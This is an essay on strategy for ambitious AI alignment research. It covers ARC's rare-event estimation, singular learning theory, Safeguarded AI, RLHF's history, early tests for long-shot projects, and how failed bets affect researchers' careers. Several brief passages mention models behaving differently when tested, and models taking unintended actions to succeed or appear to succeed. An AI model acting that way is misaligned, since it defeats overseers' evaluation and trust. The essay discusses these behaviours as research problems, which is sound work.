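The current version of the agenda tries to do better than testing. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million requests, developers who test it on a million random requests have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC wants to estimate the rate from the model's parameters instead, without having to observe a catastrophe. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the present goal as estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling.

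*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with the problem of estimating what share of the whole numbers below about a billion have an even number of prime factors. A sampler might check 1,000 of them, find that 520 do, and answer 52%. ARC's kind of estimator would start by assuming that even and odd are equally likely and that the result for one number gives no information about any other. Checking the same 1,000 numbers would then change its estimate only for those numbers, so its overall answer would still be 50% to six significant figures. The true share is extremely close to 50%.

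An estimator like this fails if the numbers follow a pattern it doesn't account for, and a trained network is full of patterns. ARC therefore needs a way to find those patterns and supply them to the estimator. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". He adds that ARC has spent very little time on handling real-world data or deciding what behaviour to reward.

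Progress on the first part has been much better. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling, at least when the network's parameters are random. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the team's earlier finding that methods that look inside a model beat naive sampling for rare outputs. The team then moved to simpler networks and more general theory. Another ARC researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022.

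It is hard to say whether ARC has moved closer to its goal or retreated from it. Xu's 2023 interview was about detecting answers that are good for the wrong reasons. That work has mostly been set aside for now, and nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined conjecture. But successful mathematics also often looks, to the people doing it, like narrowing a vague problem until part of it becomes solvable.

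Christiano, who gives ARC's most ambitious goals a 10% chance of success, says they depend on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training, and he gives this less than even odds. ARC may also get a quicker test than agent foundations ever had. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months.

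Christiano describes the agenda as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20% to 30% likely. If that is independent of ARC's 10% chance of success, there is a 2% to 3% chance that its method both works and is needed. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he says one of the main arguments against working on such a project is that existing methods may work in principle but developers may apply them too carelessly. In that case, more people improving those methods would do more good than a new theory. The commenter he was answering doubted there were many methods to improve, since most of what companies do looked to him like ordinary reinforcement learning. If the commenter is right, the backup is worth more than Christiano estimates.

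*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* compares the search for explanations to the training of language models. Large models learned a great many facts and the theories that connect them, though before anyone had trained one, a sceptic could have given good reasons why this would never happen. The comparison is a reason not to dismiss ARC's method for sounding impossible, although many methods that sounded impossible did turn out to be impossible.

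### Learning theory, guarantees and natural abstractions

Timaeus, founded in 2023, borrowed its central idea from an existing branch of mathematics. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains why a learner prefers some solutions to others that fit the data about equally well. In its simplest form, the theory scores a solution as

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

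where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average error. The learning coefficient λ is lower if many nearby settings of the parameters work equally well. The learner favours the solution with the lowest *F*.

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.30 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.29 and a λ of 50. The simple solution has the lower score when there is little data, but the complex one does after about 43,000 examples. What the model has learned may therefore change abruptly even though the training process hasn't. Developers could use a theory that predicted such changes to decide when to intervene.

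The formula describes an idealised statistical learner, which gradient descent only resembles. Timaeus was therefore betting that an already sound theory would apply to real networks. Its founders, who now work at Resolution, say the agenda is one of the few to have connected pure theory to practical applications on models with billions of parameters, though it hasn't yet changed how companies train their most capable models. It looks like a better bet than MIRI's because the mathematics already existed and researchers could test it on current models, but three years is too short to judge its benefits for safety.

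ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with £59 million, aims for something closer to an engineer's guarantee. People would write a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI acts in and specify what must not happen there. AI systems would then have to prove that a proposed action or controller keeps the risk below an agreed level, in a form that a trusted program can check.

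Checking proofs is the easy part, and chip designers already do it. The model of the world is more doubtful. If a proof puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, nobody can claim that the overall risk is much below 5%. The approach was therefore much more likely to work for a power grid, where engineers know most of what matters, than for an AI that talks to millions of people. Resolution's founders note that theorists have proved safety guarantees for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and they don't plan to attempt those proofs themselves.

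John Wentworth, whose criticism of easy problems appeared earlier, has also worked on an ambitious agenda. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different minds will tend to settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, if you know how bent a coin is, seeing some of its 1,000 tosses doesn't help you predict the others, and you could estimate the bend from any few hundred of them. Two observers who saw different tosses would therefore both find the bend useful to track. If concepts like "tree" and "human" resemble the bend in this way, people might be able to find them inside an AI and use them to specify its goals.

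Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since proved theorems about when one mind's summary must correspond to another's. But human values may be much harder to summarise than a bent coin. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) was unsure whether the hypothesis was correct and whether it would lead to a practical way to extract an AI's concepts. The agenda needed very few people, so it could be a reasonable bet even if it was unlikely to succeed.

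### Learning from human feedback

The technique that did become standard started out looking quite different from all of these. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, wanted to train AI to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score *r*, with

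P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

A clip should win a comparison against one that scores a point lower about 73% of the time. The robot then practised until it scored highly, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip.

Irving later helped bring the method to language models at OpenAI. In 2019 the company used it to adjust a model's style and produce summaries. By early 2022, people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model that lacked this training but had more than 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT came out that November, and other companies soon adopted the method.

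When this work began, its method was mostly incremental but its aim was more ambitious. Researchers had been training simple agents on human feedback for about a decade, and each experiment gave a clear result within hours or days. Some of the people involved saw the work as a first step towards supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. They could pursue that distant goal through a series of small experiments that were likely to work, which is a very different bet from developing a theory that is useless until most of it is finished.

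But if success means getting a superhuman system to do what people intend, learning from human feedback hasn't succeeded either. Christiano himself writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and he expects further training to produce models that take unintended actions in order to succeed or appear to succeed. The method may also have done harm by making language models popular products and so speeding up the race to build better ones. People who call it a success usually mean that companies use it. Agent foundations failed completely by that standard, but it would be unfair to judge learning from human feedback by whether companies use it and agent foundations by whether it solved alignment.

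### What six agendas can show

None of the six ambitious agendas has reached its original goal. The table shows how likely that would be if the agendas were independent and all had the same chance of success. The last column includes only the two agendas at MIRI, since the other four are unfinished.

| Chance of success for each agenda | None of six succeeds | Neither of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|
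| 1% | 94% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 81% |
| 40% | 5% | 36% |

The record is therefore some evidence against giving a new agenda of this kind a 40% chance of success, but it provides almost no evidence for choosing between 1% and 10%. Even this conclusion assumes that people could agree on what counts as success. The record also leaves out agendas that ended so early that few people remember them.

Research can be valuable without reaching its goal. Shimi wrote that he wouldn't bet on any alignment proposal of the time but wanted more work on many of them, because science tends to advance through "productive mistakes". He pointed out that Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's. He disagreed with parts of ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge but thought it had pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't.

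Copernicus, Newton and Darwin are examples picked in hindsight, but some of the benefits of these agendas are already visible. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others took it seriously, and with inspiring or supporting other researchers who did useful work. ARC's work on estimators concerns what a gambler with limited computing power should believe about an unproved statement, which is close to the question behind logical induction.

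Any such tally should include indirect harm. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. And some of the people these agendas trained would have entered the field anyway.

### AI assistance and the odds for theory

Past theorists worked almost entirely by hand, so their record may understate the odds for anyone starting now. In October 2026 Resolution published a formal version of a major theorem by Heisuke Hironaka. He proved in 1964 that any shape defined by polynomial equations, however many sharp points or crossings it has, comes from a smooth shape in a controlled way. Watanabe's singular learning theory depends on this result to calculate λ, because a neural network's best solutions form shapes with many such points.

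A formal version spells out every step so that a computer can check it. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a Resolution researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan. One agent then directed others, which did the mathematics and wrote about 600,000 lines in the proof language Lean. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000 in computing, less than 2% of what MIRI spent in 2020. Resolution says it has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

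The agents were following a proof that mathematicians had known for 62 years, and their plan stayed close to the existing literature, which is easier than discovering a theorem. But AI systems have also been producing new mathematics, and Resolution's founders cite the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. MIRI gave up on its 2017 programme partly because it was moving too slowly, so working much faster could matter a great deal to a similar project.

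How much AI assistance helps depends on where a project is likely to fail. The long shot with five steps, each with a 40% chance of success, has an overall chance of about 1%. Suppose three of the steps are mathematical and the other two concern whether the theory applies to real AI. If AI assistance raises the chance of each mathematical step to 90%, the project's chance rises to about 12%. Even if it makes the mathematical steps certain, the project's chance can't exceed 16%.

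AI should therefore help most where researchers have already turned their ideas into clear problems. ARC has many such problems about estimating the behaviour of random networks, and is hiring someone to lead its automation. But it has no well-defined conjecture about detecting good answers that arise for bad reasons, so there is nothing yet for an AI to prove. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say current AI systems lack the judgement of the best human researchers.

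Faster theoretical research might also revive work that others have given up. When MIRI cut its agent foundations team, one commenter drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research should be ready in case AI could soon help with it. He dropped the letter after talking to the team and deciding that its members would do better in an organisation that believed in the work.

AI progress that speeds up theorists also leaves them less time. If AI makes them five times as fast but superhuman systems arrive in two years instead of ten, they will get as much done as they would have in ten years without AI's help.

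## Designing a long shot so that partial results have value

MIRI supported agent foundations for about a decade before its leaders lost hope in it, and the work produced much less than the team was aiming for. A researcher starting a long shot can plan for both problems by looking for a way to learn early whether the project will fail, and by choosing a version that produces something useful even if it fails.

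### The value of an early test

The long shot in the worked example takes three years and has an expected value of 2.0, or 0.67 a year. The safe project has an expected value of 0.9, or 0.3 a year.

Now suppose the researcher spends the first three months of the long shot on a test. If her idea is a theory of what it means for an AI to have a goal, she might train small networks to pursue goals she has chosen and see whether the theory can identify them. Every idea that would eventually succeed passes the test, and 80% of those that would fail do not. The share of ideas that pass is

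0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208,

and the chance of success after passing is 0.01 / 0.208, or about 4.8%. Only about one idea in five needs the remaining 2.75 years, so an attempt takes 0.25 + 0.208 × 2.75 = 0.82 years on average. In 30 years she could try about 36 ideas instead of ten, which raises her chance of at least one success from about 10% to about 30%.

The test is less useful if it rejects good ideas. A theory of goals might fail on small networks because they are too simple to have anything like a goal, yet work well on large ones. In the last column of the table, the test rejects half of the ideas that would have succeeded.

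| | No test | Good test | Bad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that continue after three months | 100% | 20.8% | 20.3% |
| Chance of success for those that continue | 1% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Average time per attempt | 3 years | 0.82 years | 0.81 years |
| Expected value per attempt | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected value per year | 0.67 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Even the bad test nearly doubles the value per year, but only because she has another idea with a 1% chance ready whenever one fails. If this is her only long shot and she would otherwise do safe work, three years are worth about 2.7 units with the good test, 1.7 with the bad one, and 2.0 with no test, so she would do better to skip the bad test. Someone with a single unusual idea should therefore be slower to drop it than someone with many ideas, who can test them harshly.

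Structural biologists have run cheap, staged trials on a large scale. In *Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo (2022) studied laboratories that worked out the shapes of proteins under a $1.3 billion American programme. Each trial had several stages and normally stopped at the first failure, and 98% of trials failed. The laboratories tried 71% of the proteins only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times. Using a model of how the laboratories made decisions, Zhuo estimates that they would have produced 51% less if they had pursued only what looked most productive at the time. But these laboratories had a huge supply of proteins to try and could tell when a trial had failed, and alignment researchers often have neither advantage.

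It may help if someone other than the researcher can stop a project. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, studied ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose staff can shrink, extend or end projects already under way. Staff made changes often, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. The projects they cut back were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up the same size. This suggests staff were cutting the weaker projects, though the cuts may have caused some of the difference.

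### Which part to try first

Many projects have several parts that must all work, and the order in which a researcher attempts them affects how soon she discovers a failure. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) argues against the common habit of starting with the easy parts. He used to do this, but when he reached the hard part he would find an obstacle that forced him to abandon the plan. After more than a year of little progress, he changed his approach and began finishing a project about every four months, though he had made other changes too.

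Steinhardt advises starting with whatever provides the most information per unit of time, which usually means parts that are quick to try and likely to fail. These aren't always the hardest parts. A long calculation may be hard work, but if the researcher has done many like it, it will almost certainly succeed and she will learn little by finishing it.

He offers two ways to measure this. In his example, one task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while another takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the short task saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, because if it fails there is no need to do the long one. Starting with the long task saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the short one should come first. The second measure assumes that a failure can appear at any point during a task, at a steady rate of

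−ln(*p*) / *T*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *T* is the time the task takes. The rate is 0.21 per hour for the short task and 0.23 for the long one, which reverses the order. The two tasks are so close that the choice hardly matters.

Steinhardt considered the first measure impractical for more than two tasks because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. But there is an exact shortcut, which comes from the problem of testing a machine's parts one at a time until one is found to be faulty. *Sequential testing of n-out-of-n systems* (Rostami, Creemers and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule: do the steps in increasing order of *c* / (1 − *p*), where *c* is a step's cost and *p* is its probability of success. Comparing two neighbouring steps shows why this works. Doing step 1 first costs *c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ on average, since step 2 is necessary only if step 1 succeeds. Doing step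 2 first costs *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁. The first order has the lower average cost exactly when *c*₁ / (1 − *p*₁) is less than *c*₂ / (1 − *p*₂).

The table applies the rule to a three-year long shot with three parts.

| Part | Months | Chance of success | Months ÷ chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build software for full-size models | 12 | 80% | 60 |
| Prove the main theorem | 18 | 25% | 24 |
| Check the central assumption on small networks | 6 | 5% | 6.3 |

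The project has a 1% chance of success whatever order the researcher works in. An attempt takes an average of 27.6 months if she starts at the top of the table and 7.1 months if she starts at the bottom.

Researchers can't always choose the order of their steps. Drug developers, for example, test on animals before people, and many such restrictions can make the best order very hard to calculate. Steinhardt suggests first trying a version of a later step that takes less work. A researcher can inspect a few thousand examples before assembling a full dataset, or "cheat" on one component by giving it information it wouldn't have in practice. A team that hopes to train honest models with a lie detector could first act as a perfect detector itself, using questions for which it already knows the model's true beliefs. If even that doesn't make the model honest, there is little point in building a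 real detector.

However, a failed experiment may rule out very little. Steinhardt warns that someone who says an approach doesn't work may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. He therefore looks for why it failed and asks whether other versions would fail for the same reason. He once spent months on several approaches to a problem before realising that they all failed for the same reason, which he could have worked out within a couple of weeks. A researcher who drops an idea after one failure without knowing why it failed risks using the bad test, which discards half of the good ideas.

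### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

After turning away from full reverse-engineering, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made early tests a routine part of its work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the researchers first choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task where success would convince them that they had moved closer to that goal.

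Exploratory projects can start without a task. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that their findings help with. The team recommends extending the period at most once if they can't find one. It also suggests pausing every few days to ask what the main idea is, and reviewing the project with someone who isn't working on it.

One such project compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its answer. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider an answer but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of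 the reasoning model's performance.

A project from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic shows why he prefers to save tasks for a final check. It began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored without a clear goal for a month or two, until they found a pattern of activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They needed this pattern before they could ask anything measurable, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to trick. With a two-week limit and one extension, they might have stopped before they found the pattern.

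The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, which are full of things nobody has studied. It doubts that many other researchers have both advantages. It concedes that strict time limits might make the field miss some breakthroughs, and it allows longer for slow work such as designing new kinds of network. A researcher can also keep working on the same problem by spending two weeks on each of several approaches.

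Some long shots have no good proxy task yet. People predicted for years that models would behave differently during tests, but apart from minor signs, nobody observed it before 2025. A two-week project in 2022 would probably have found nothing, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that the problem wasn't real. The team usually recommends waiting until models are capable enough to study, which makes sense only if there will still be time to act on the results.

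Where good measurements exist, AI agents can run early tests very quickly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each method for reducing an alignment failure received about 30 minutes of training, and the agents scored roughly 150 methods for a typical failure. But methods that the agents tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, and the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high. The team therefore also judged the methods on a benchmark hidden from the agents. This approach helps little with a theory that has no benchmark.

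### What a failed project can leave behind

If every failure left something worth 0.5 units, the long shot's expected value would rise from 2.0 to about 2.5. The choice would also depend less on estimating the odds accurately, because the chance of success the long shot needs to beat the safe project would fall from 0.45% to about 0.2%. A researcher who chose the long shot after estimating a 1% chance would still have made the better choice if the true figure were 0.3%.

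Tools often remain useful after the plan that produced them fails. Sparse autoencoders, for example, still help researchers make unexpected discoveries. Datasets can last just as long, because people can use them without accepting the theory they were meant to test. A good definition can last even longer. Logical induction is still a precise account of how to reason about unproved statements, whether or not agent foundations ever helps with deep learning.

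An impossibility result shows that no method of a certain kind can work, so other researchers can stop looking for one. For example, nobody can work out what a person wants from their behaviour alone. Someone who always orders tea may prefer tea, or may prefer coffee and always choose badly. An AI that learns human values by watching people therefore also needs an assumption about the mistakes people make.

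Researchers can also document an obstacle without proving that it is permanent. Beth Barnes's experiments on debate ended with a flaw that her team couldn't fix, so later researchers knew what problem a better version had to solve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly documents the unsolved problems of a whole field, with contributors from more than a dozen organisations.

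Resolution's founders aim both to solve alignment and to demonstrate theoretical and empirical reasons why it is hard. They stayed outside the AI companies partly because they could more easily raise the alarm from there if they found only obstacles. They also expect some ideas from long-term agendas to improve current training methods, and point out that research on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures that complexity theorists may be able to settle.

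A report that something failed is worth much less if it doesn't explain why. Steinhardt is far less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless they come with an insight into the cause. MIRI had no such explanation for the failure of its undisclosed programme.

Early tests reduce the value of fallbacks, because a project that ends after three months has little time to produce one. If only projects that run for the full three years produce the fallback worth 0.5 units, it adds an average of about 0.1 units per attempt with the good test, instead of 0.5 without a test. Testing is still worthwhile, since it raises the yield from about 0.8 units a year to about 2.6.

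### When the fallback becomes the project

A fallback usually takes time away from the main goal. If securing those 0.5 units lowers the chance of success from 1% to below 0.75%, the researcher loses more than she gains. She may not notice, because the fallback produces results she can show people, while the long shot mostly doesn't.

Richard Ngo described a similar danger in his comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Research on stopping models from acting differently during tests could be a step towards fixing misaligned models, he said, but researchers could also drift into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The founders of Resolution worry that even their own organisation could be drawn towards urgent work on systems less capable than superintelligence.

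In grant-funded science, safer goals can displace riskier ones before the research begins. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (Franssen, Scholten and colleagues, 2018) examined five large grants to senior researchers in the Netherlands, three from the European Research Council and two from the Dutch national funder. The applicants could propose almost anything, but they kept the risky elements outside the core of their projects, where they could fail without endangering the rest. In the geosciences projects, postdocs took the riskier parts and PhD students the safer ones, because the students had to finish a dissertation. A geosciences professor said that a proposal made up only of innovative research would never win funding, because reviewers always ask how the applicant knows it will work.

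Some of these projects had been riskier at an earlier stage. One geosciences grant funded work on a discovery that a postdoc had made by accident while the group was collecting data for other purposes. A mathematician whose first application failed spent about a year finding evidence that her method would work, and then won the grant. She didn't see why anyone would want risk in research. In effect, she had run the early test before asking for five years of money. That is good design, but it means the grant didn't pay for the riskiest part of the work.

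Franssen and colleagues compared these grants with three Spinoza prizes, which Dutch scientists receive without submitting a proposal. One winner hired a geneticist for a group with no background in genetics, and another organised about 500 scholars to build an encyclopedia. The prizewinners departed further from the norms of their fields than the grant holders did, but the team found it hard to judge whether the prizewinners took more risk. Eight awards to very successful people are too few to show how common the pattern is, but researchers in other studies also describe it. Scientists in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* report cutting risky parts out of their proposals. Dutch and Swiss researchers in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* complain that people design projects to win funding instead of pursuing the ideas they consider original.

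An alignment researcher can keep a project focused on the risky question by choosing fallbacks that the long shot needs anyway. To test a theory of goals, for example, she has to train networks whose goals she knows, and other people can then use those networks to test rival theories. If a fallback needs separate work, she can limit the time she spends on it. Suppose one day a week is enough to secure the 0.5 units and lowers the chance of success by a fifth. The project is then worth about 2.1 units, slightly more than it would be without the fallback. If the fallback takes two days a week and lowers the chance by two-fifths, the project is worth only 1.7 units.

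## Career stage and the cost of a failed bet

The long shot in the worked example fails 99 times in 100, and an early test shortens most of those failures but does not prevent them. A researcher who takes such bets will probably have to explain a failed project to her next employer or funder. How much the failure hurts her career depends on what she has already achieved and who pays her.

### What four researchers stand to lose

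If a PhD student's only project fails, she may have no papers when she applies for jobs. Her supervisor, who knows her work best, has mostly watched her get stuck and may struggle to write a strong reference. She also loses chances to improve, because in three years she could have finished six narrow projects and learned from each.

An independent researcher on short grants faces similar losses without a university's support. Her income stops if a funder doesn't renew her grant, and if she works alone, there may be nobody who knows her well enough to recommend her.

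When a project fails, an employee of an AI company keeps her salary and can often move to another project, though she may fall behind colleagues whose work the company used. A tenured professor also keeps her job. She can lose grants and citations, but the failure may do the most harm to students whose dissertations depended on her idea.

Two long shots with the same odds and payoff can also differ a lot in how much failure harms a researcher's career, because a failed project can still leave her better qualified. If she spends three years training hundreds of small networks to test a theory of goals, she learns to run large experiments, a skill employers value even if the theory is wrong. She will find it harder to get her next job if she spends those years on mathematics that nobody else uses, unless she can show why the approach failed.

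### What early setbacks do to a career

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 561 who narrowly won one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, and the two groups had looked similar beforehand. A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. But among the near-miss scientists who stayed, 16.1% of papers over the next five years were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The team concluded that the setback itself seemed to improve the scientists who persevered.

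A later replication of the analysis, using 109,624 applications to 14 funding programmes, casts doubt on that conclusion. Among people near the funding line who later applied again, the earlier losers did have more citations. The difference disappeared when the analysis included everyone near the line, whether or not they applied again. Losers with many citations were probably the most likely to reapply, which would make the losers who reapplied look stronger even if losing had not helped them.

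*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compares 408 applicants who won funding from the UK's Medical Research Council with 406 who reached the final stage and lost. The winners later obtained much more research money but, overall, did not publish more or receive more citations. Among women, however, winners received more citations than losers.

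An early rejection therefore seems to hurt people's chances of staying in research and getting funding more than it hurts the quality of their work. These studies looked at rejected grant applications rather than failed projects, and a researcher whose project fails also loses the years she spent on it.

Researchers leaving the field after a failure can change which project has the higher expected value. Suppose any failure raises a young researcher's chance of leaving alignment by 12.6 percentage points, and she would otherwise complete nine more three-year projects worth 0.9 units each. Each failure then reduces the expected value of her later work by 0.126 × 8.1, or about 1 unit. Weighted by each project's chance of failure, this loss lowers the long shot's value from 2.0 to 1.0 and the safe project's from 0.9 to 0.8, so the long shot's lead shrinks from 1.1 units to 0.2.

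If she expects superintelligence within six years, she has time for only one more project after this one, and the lead stays at about 1.0. Short timelines can make a long shot less likely to succeed in time, but they also make an early failure less damaging because less of the career remains.

### Exploring over an academic life

*Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (Horlings and Gurney, 2012) traced the publications of 43 condensed matter physicists. As PhD students, they typically worked in one problem area. As postdocs, they started between four and five new ones on average and dropped 1.7. As professors, they worked in about four at a time. Around 41% of all the areas they entered lasted five years or less, so even these mostly distinguished scientists abandoned many directions.

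As professors, they were the last-named author on about half their papers, a position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. A professor can pursue four ideas at once because other people do much of the work, but a student working alone who tries this may finish nothing.

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each. The most productive tenth switched topics less often than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more often after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less often at every stage.

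A researcher can take risks without switching topics, for example by spending a decade on one long shot. Both studies also include only people whose careers lasted long enough to study, so they can't show how many others explored widely, found nothing and left the field.

### Whether security leads to bolder research

If researchers are cautious because they fear losing their jobs, they should take more risks once they have tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* follows 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, covering the five years before and after they received it.

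The number of papers the researchers published each year rose steeply before tenure and peaked around when they received it. It then stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics and three other fields. Both the number and the share of their papers that ranked among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year declined after tenure.

Their work also became slightly more novel, by Uzzi's measure of unusual combinations of cited journals. In a comparison of each person's papers before and after tenure, the share that counted as novel rose by 1.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between subfields, or 0.7 points after allowing for differences between journals. About two-thirds of the academics started at least one new topic, but almost all of them kept at least one old topic.

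We would expect this pattern if job security encouraged risk-taking, but other explanations also fit. Novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break at tenure. Tenure could still have caused a gradual rise, because new projects take years to reach publication, but so could growing older or leading a larger group. The study also compares the academics with people who had not received tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined government laboratories. Those comparisons show that the sharp change in publication rates is specific to tenure, but not whether the other groups' work also became more novel.

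Selection may explain part of the fall in highly cited papers. Universities give tenure to people who have recently had successes, and some of those successes were lucky. We would expect these people to write fewer highly cited papers later even if they took no more risks. The study also includes only people who received tenure, so it leaves out anyone who was denied it because an early gamble failed.

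The study's comparison of topics is another reason to doubt that bolder work caused the fall. Among the roughly 5,000 academics who published on a new topic after tenure, papers on new topics were more novel and more likely to be hits than papers that continued old ones. Papers on the old topics had become much less likely to be hits than before. The comparison leaves out failed attempts, because it includes only academics who managed to publish on their new topic.

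Even if tenure caused the whole increase in novelty, the effect was small. Permanent jobs would let alignment researchers survive a failed long shot, but most might keep doing much the same work.

### The disagreement over beginners

Some people think beginners should take the boldest bets because they have little income or reputation to lose and haven't yet absorbed the field's assumptions. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) provides some support for this. In more than 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020, teams with a higher share of first-time authors wrote more disruptive papers. The pattern appeared in all 19 disciplines and all eight decades.

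However, the correlation was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption. Teams with more beginners also received fewer citations overall, although their most disruptive papers were often highly cited.

The disruption score may favour beginners because they tend to cite less popular sources. Later authors are less likely to cite those sources alongside the beginners' paper, which may raise the paper's score even if its ideas are no more original. Teams with many beginners did also cite more unusual combinations of journals, but the survey that asked authors about their own papers found problems with that measure too.

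Kamal and Baten also describe the opposing argument, the "burden of knowledge". As a field advances, people need longer training to reach its frontier and have less time left to extend it. Alignment is young, which should make the burden lighter, but its ambitious agendas often borrow difficult mathematics from older fields. Wentworth estimates that the hard problems need the technical skill of a physics postdoc, which suggests looking for experienced researchers who are new to alignment. A physicist with ten papers could bring fresh ideas and experience, and wouldn't count as a beginner in Kamal and Baten's data.

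Those who want beginners to start small also argue that narrow projects teach faster. One guide for newcomers recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then doing throwaway projects of one to five days each. Research taste, the ability to recognise promising problems and approaches, develops slowly, and many quick results give beginners more chances to find out where their judgement was wrong.

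The strength of this argument depends on how much a researcher learns from a failed long shot. For the novice in the first section, a long shot is worth 0.6 units and a safe project 0.7. Suppose three years of narrow work would raise the value of her next long shot to 2.0.

| First three years | Next three years | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow work | Long shot | 2.7 |
| Long shot that teaches her nothing | Long shot | 1.2 |
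| Long shot that teaches her as much as narrow work | Long shot | 2.6 |

If a researcher would learn as much from a long shot as from incremental work, it hardly matters which she does first. She probably wouldn't learn as much if she worked alone on a problem with no clear tests, but she might if an experienced supervisor could quickly tell her where she had gone wrong.

Starting small can also narrow a researcher's ambitions. One commenter on LessWrong speculated that people who take a job before investigating alignment for themselves tend to adopt their employer's opinions and lose the motivation or time for original work. The commenter favoured paying newcomers for one to four years of independent investigation, while accepting that it might be "a waste of hope" for most of them. Many would soon notice that they were getting nowhere and leave, which would limit the loss. But they would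 have little to show for the time, so they would need another way back into work.

### Pay and entry routes in 2026

An experienced researcher may give up a lot of money to work independently. Braun guessed that Steven Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety work. A researcher who earns $100,000 a year independently but could earn $1 million at a company gives up $2.7 million before tax over three years.

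Ignoring tax, she could instead take the job, live on $100,000 and pay nine other people to do independent research. That would do more good if they were nearly as capable as she is, but such people may be hard to find. Resolution's founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers to start new teams partly prevents funders from spending more.

It is still hard for beginners to enter the field despite the shortage. Resolution, for instance, doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, though its founders want the field to create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. They think new ideas will become especially valuable once AI can do much of the research. That change could also make the results of beginners' narrow projects less useful, though beginners would still learn from doing them.

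Fellowships are one of the main ways into alignment research. MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers in the field, offers a 12-week fellowship in early 2027 with $6,400 a month, housing, meals and a mentor. Fellows on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing and don't need machine learning experience. In its autumn 2026 call, MATS said that more than 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. According to MATS, 75% of pre-2026 fellows now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, although some would have found such jobs anyway.

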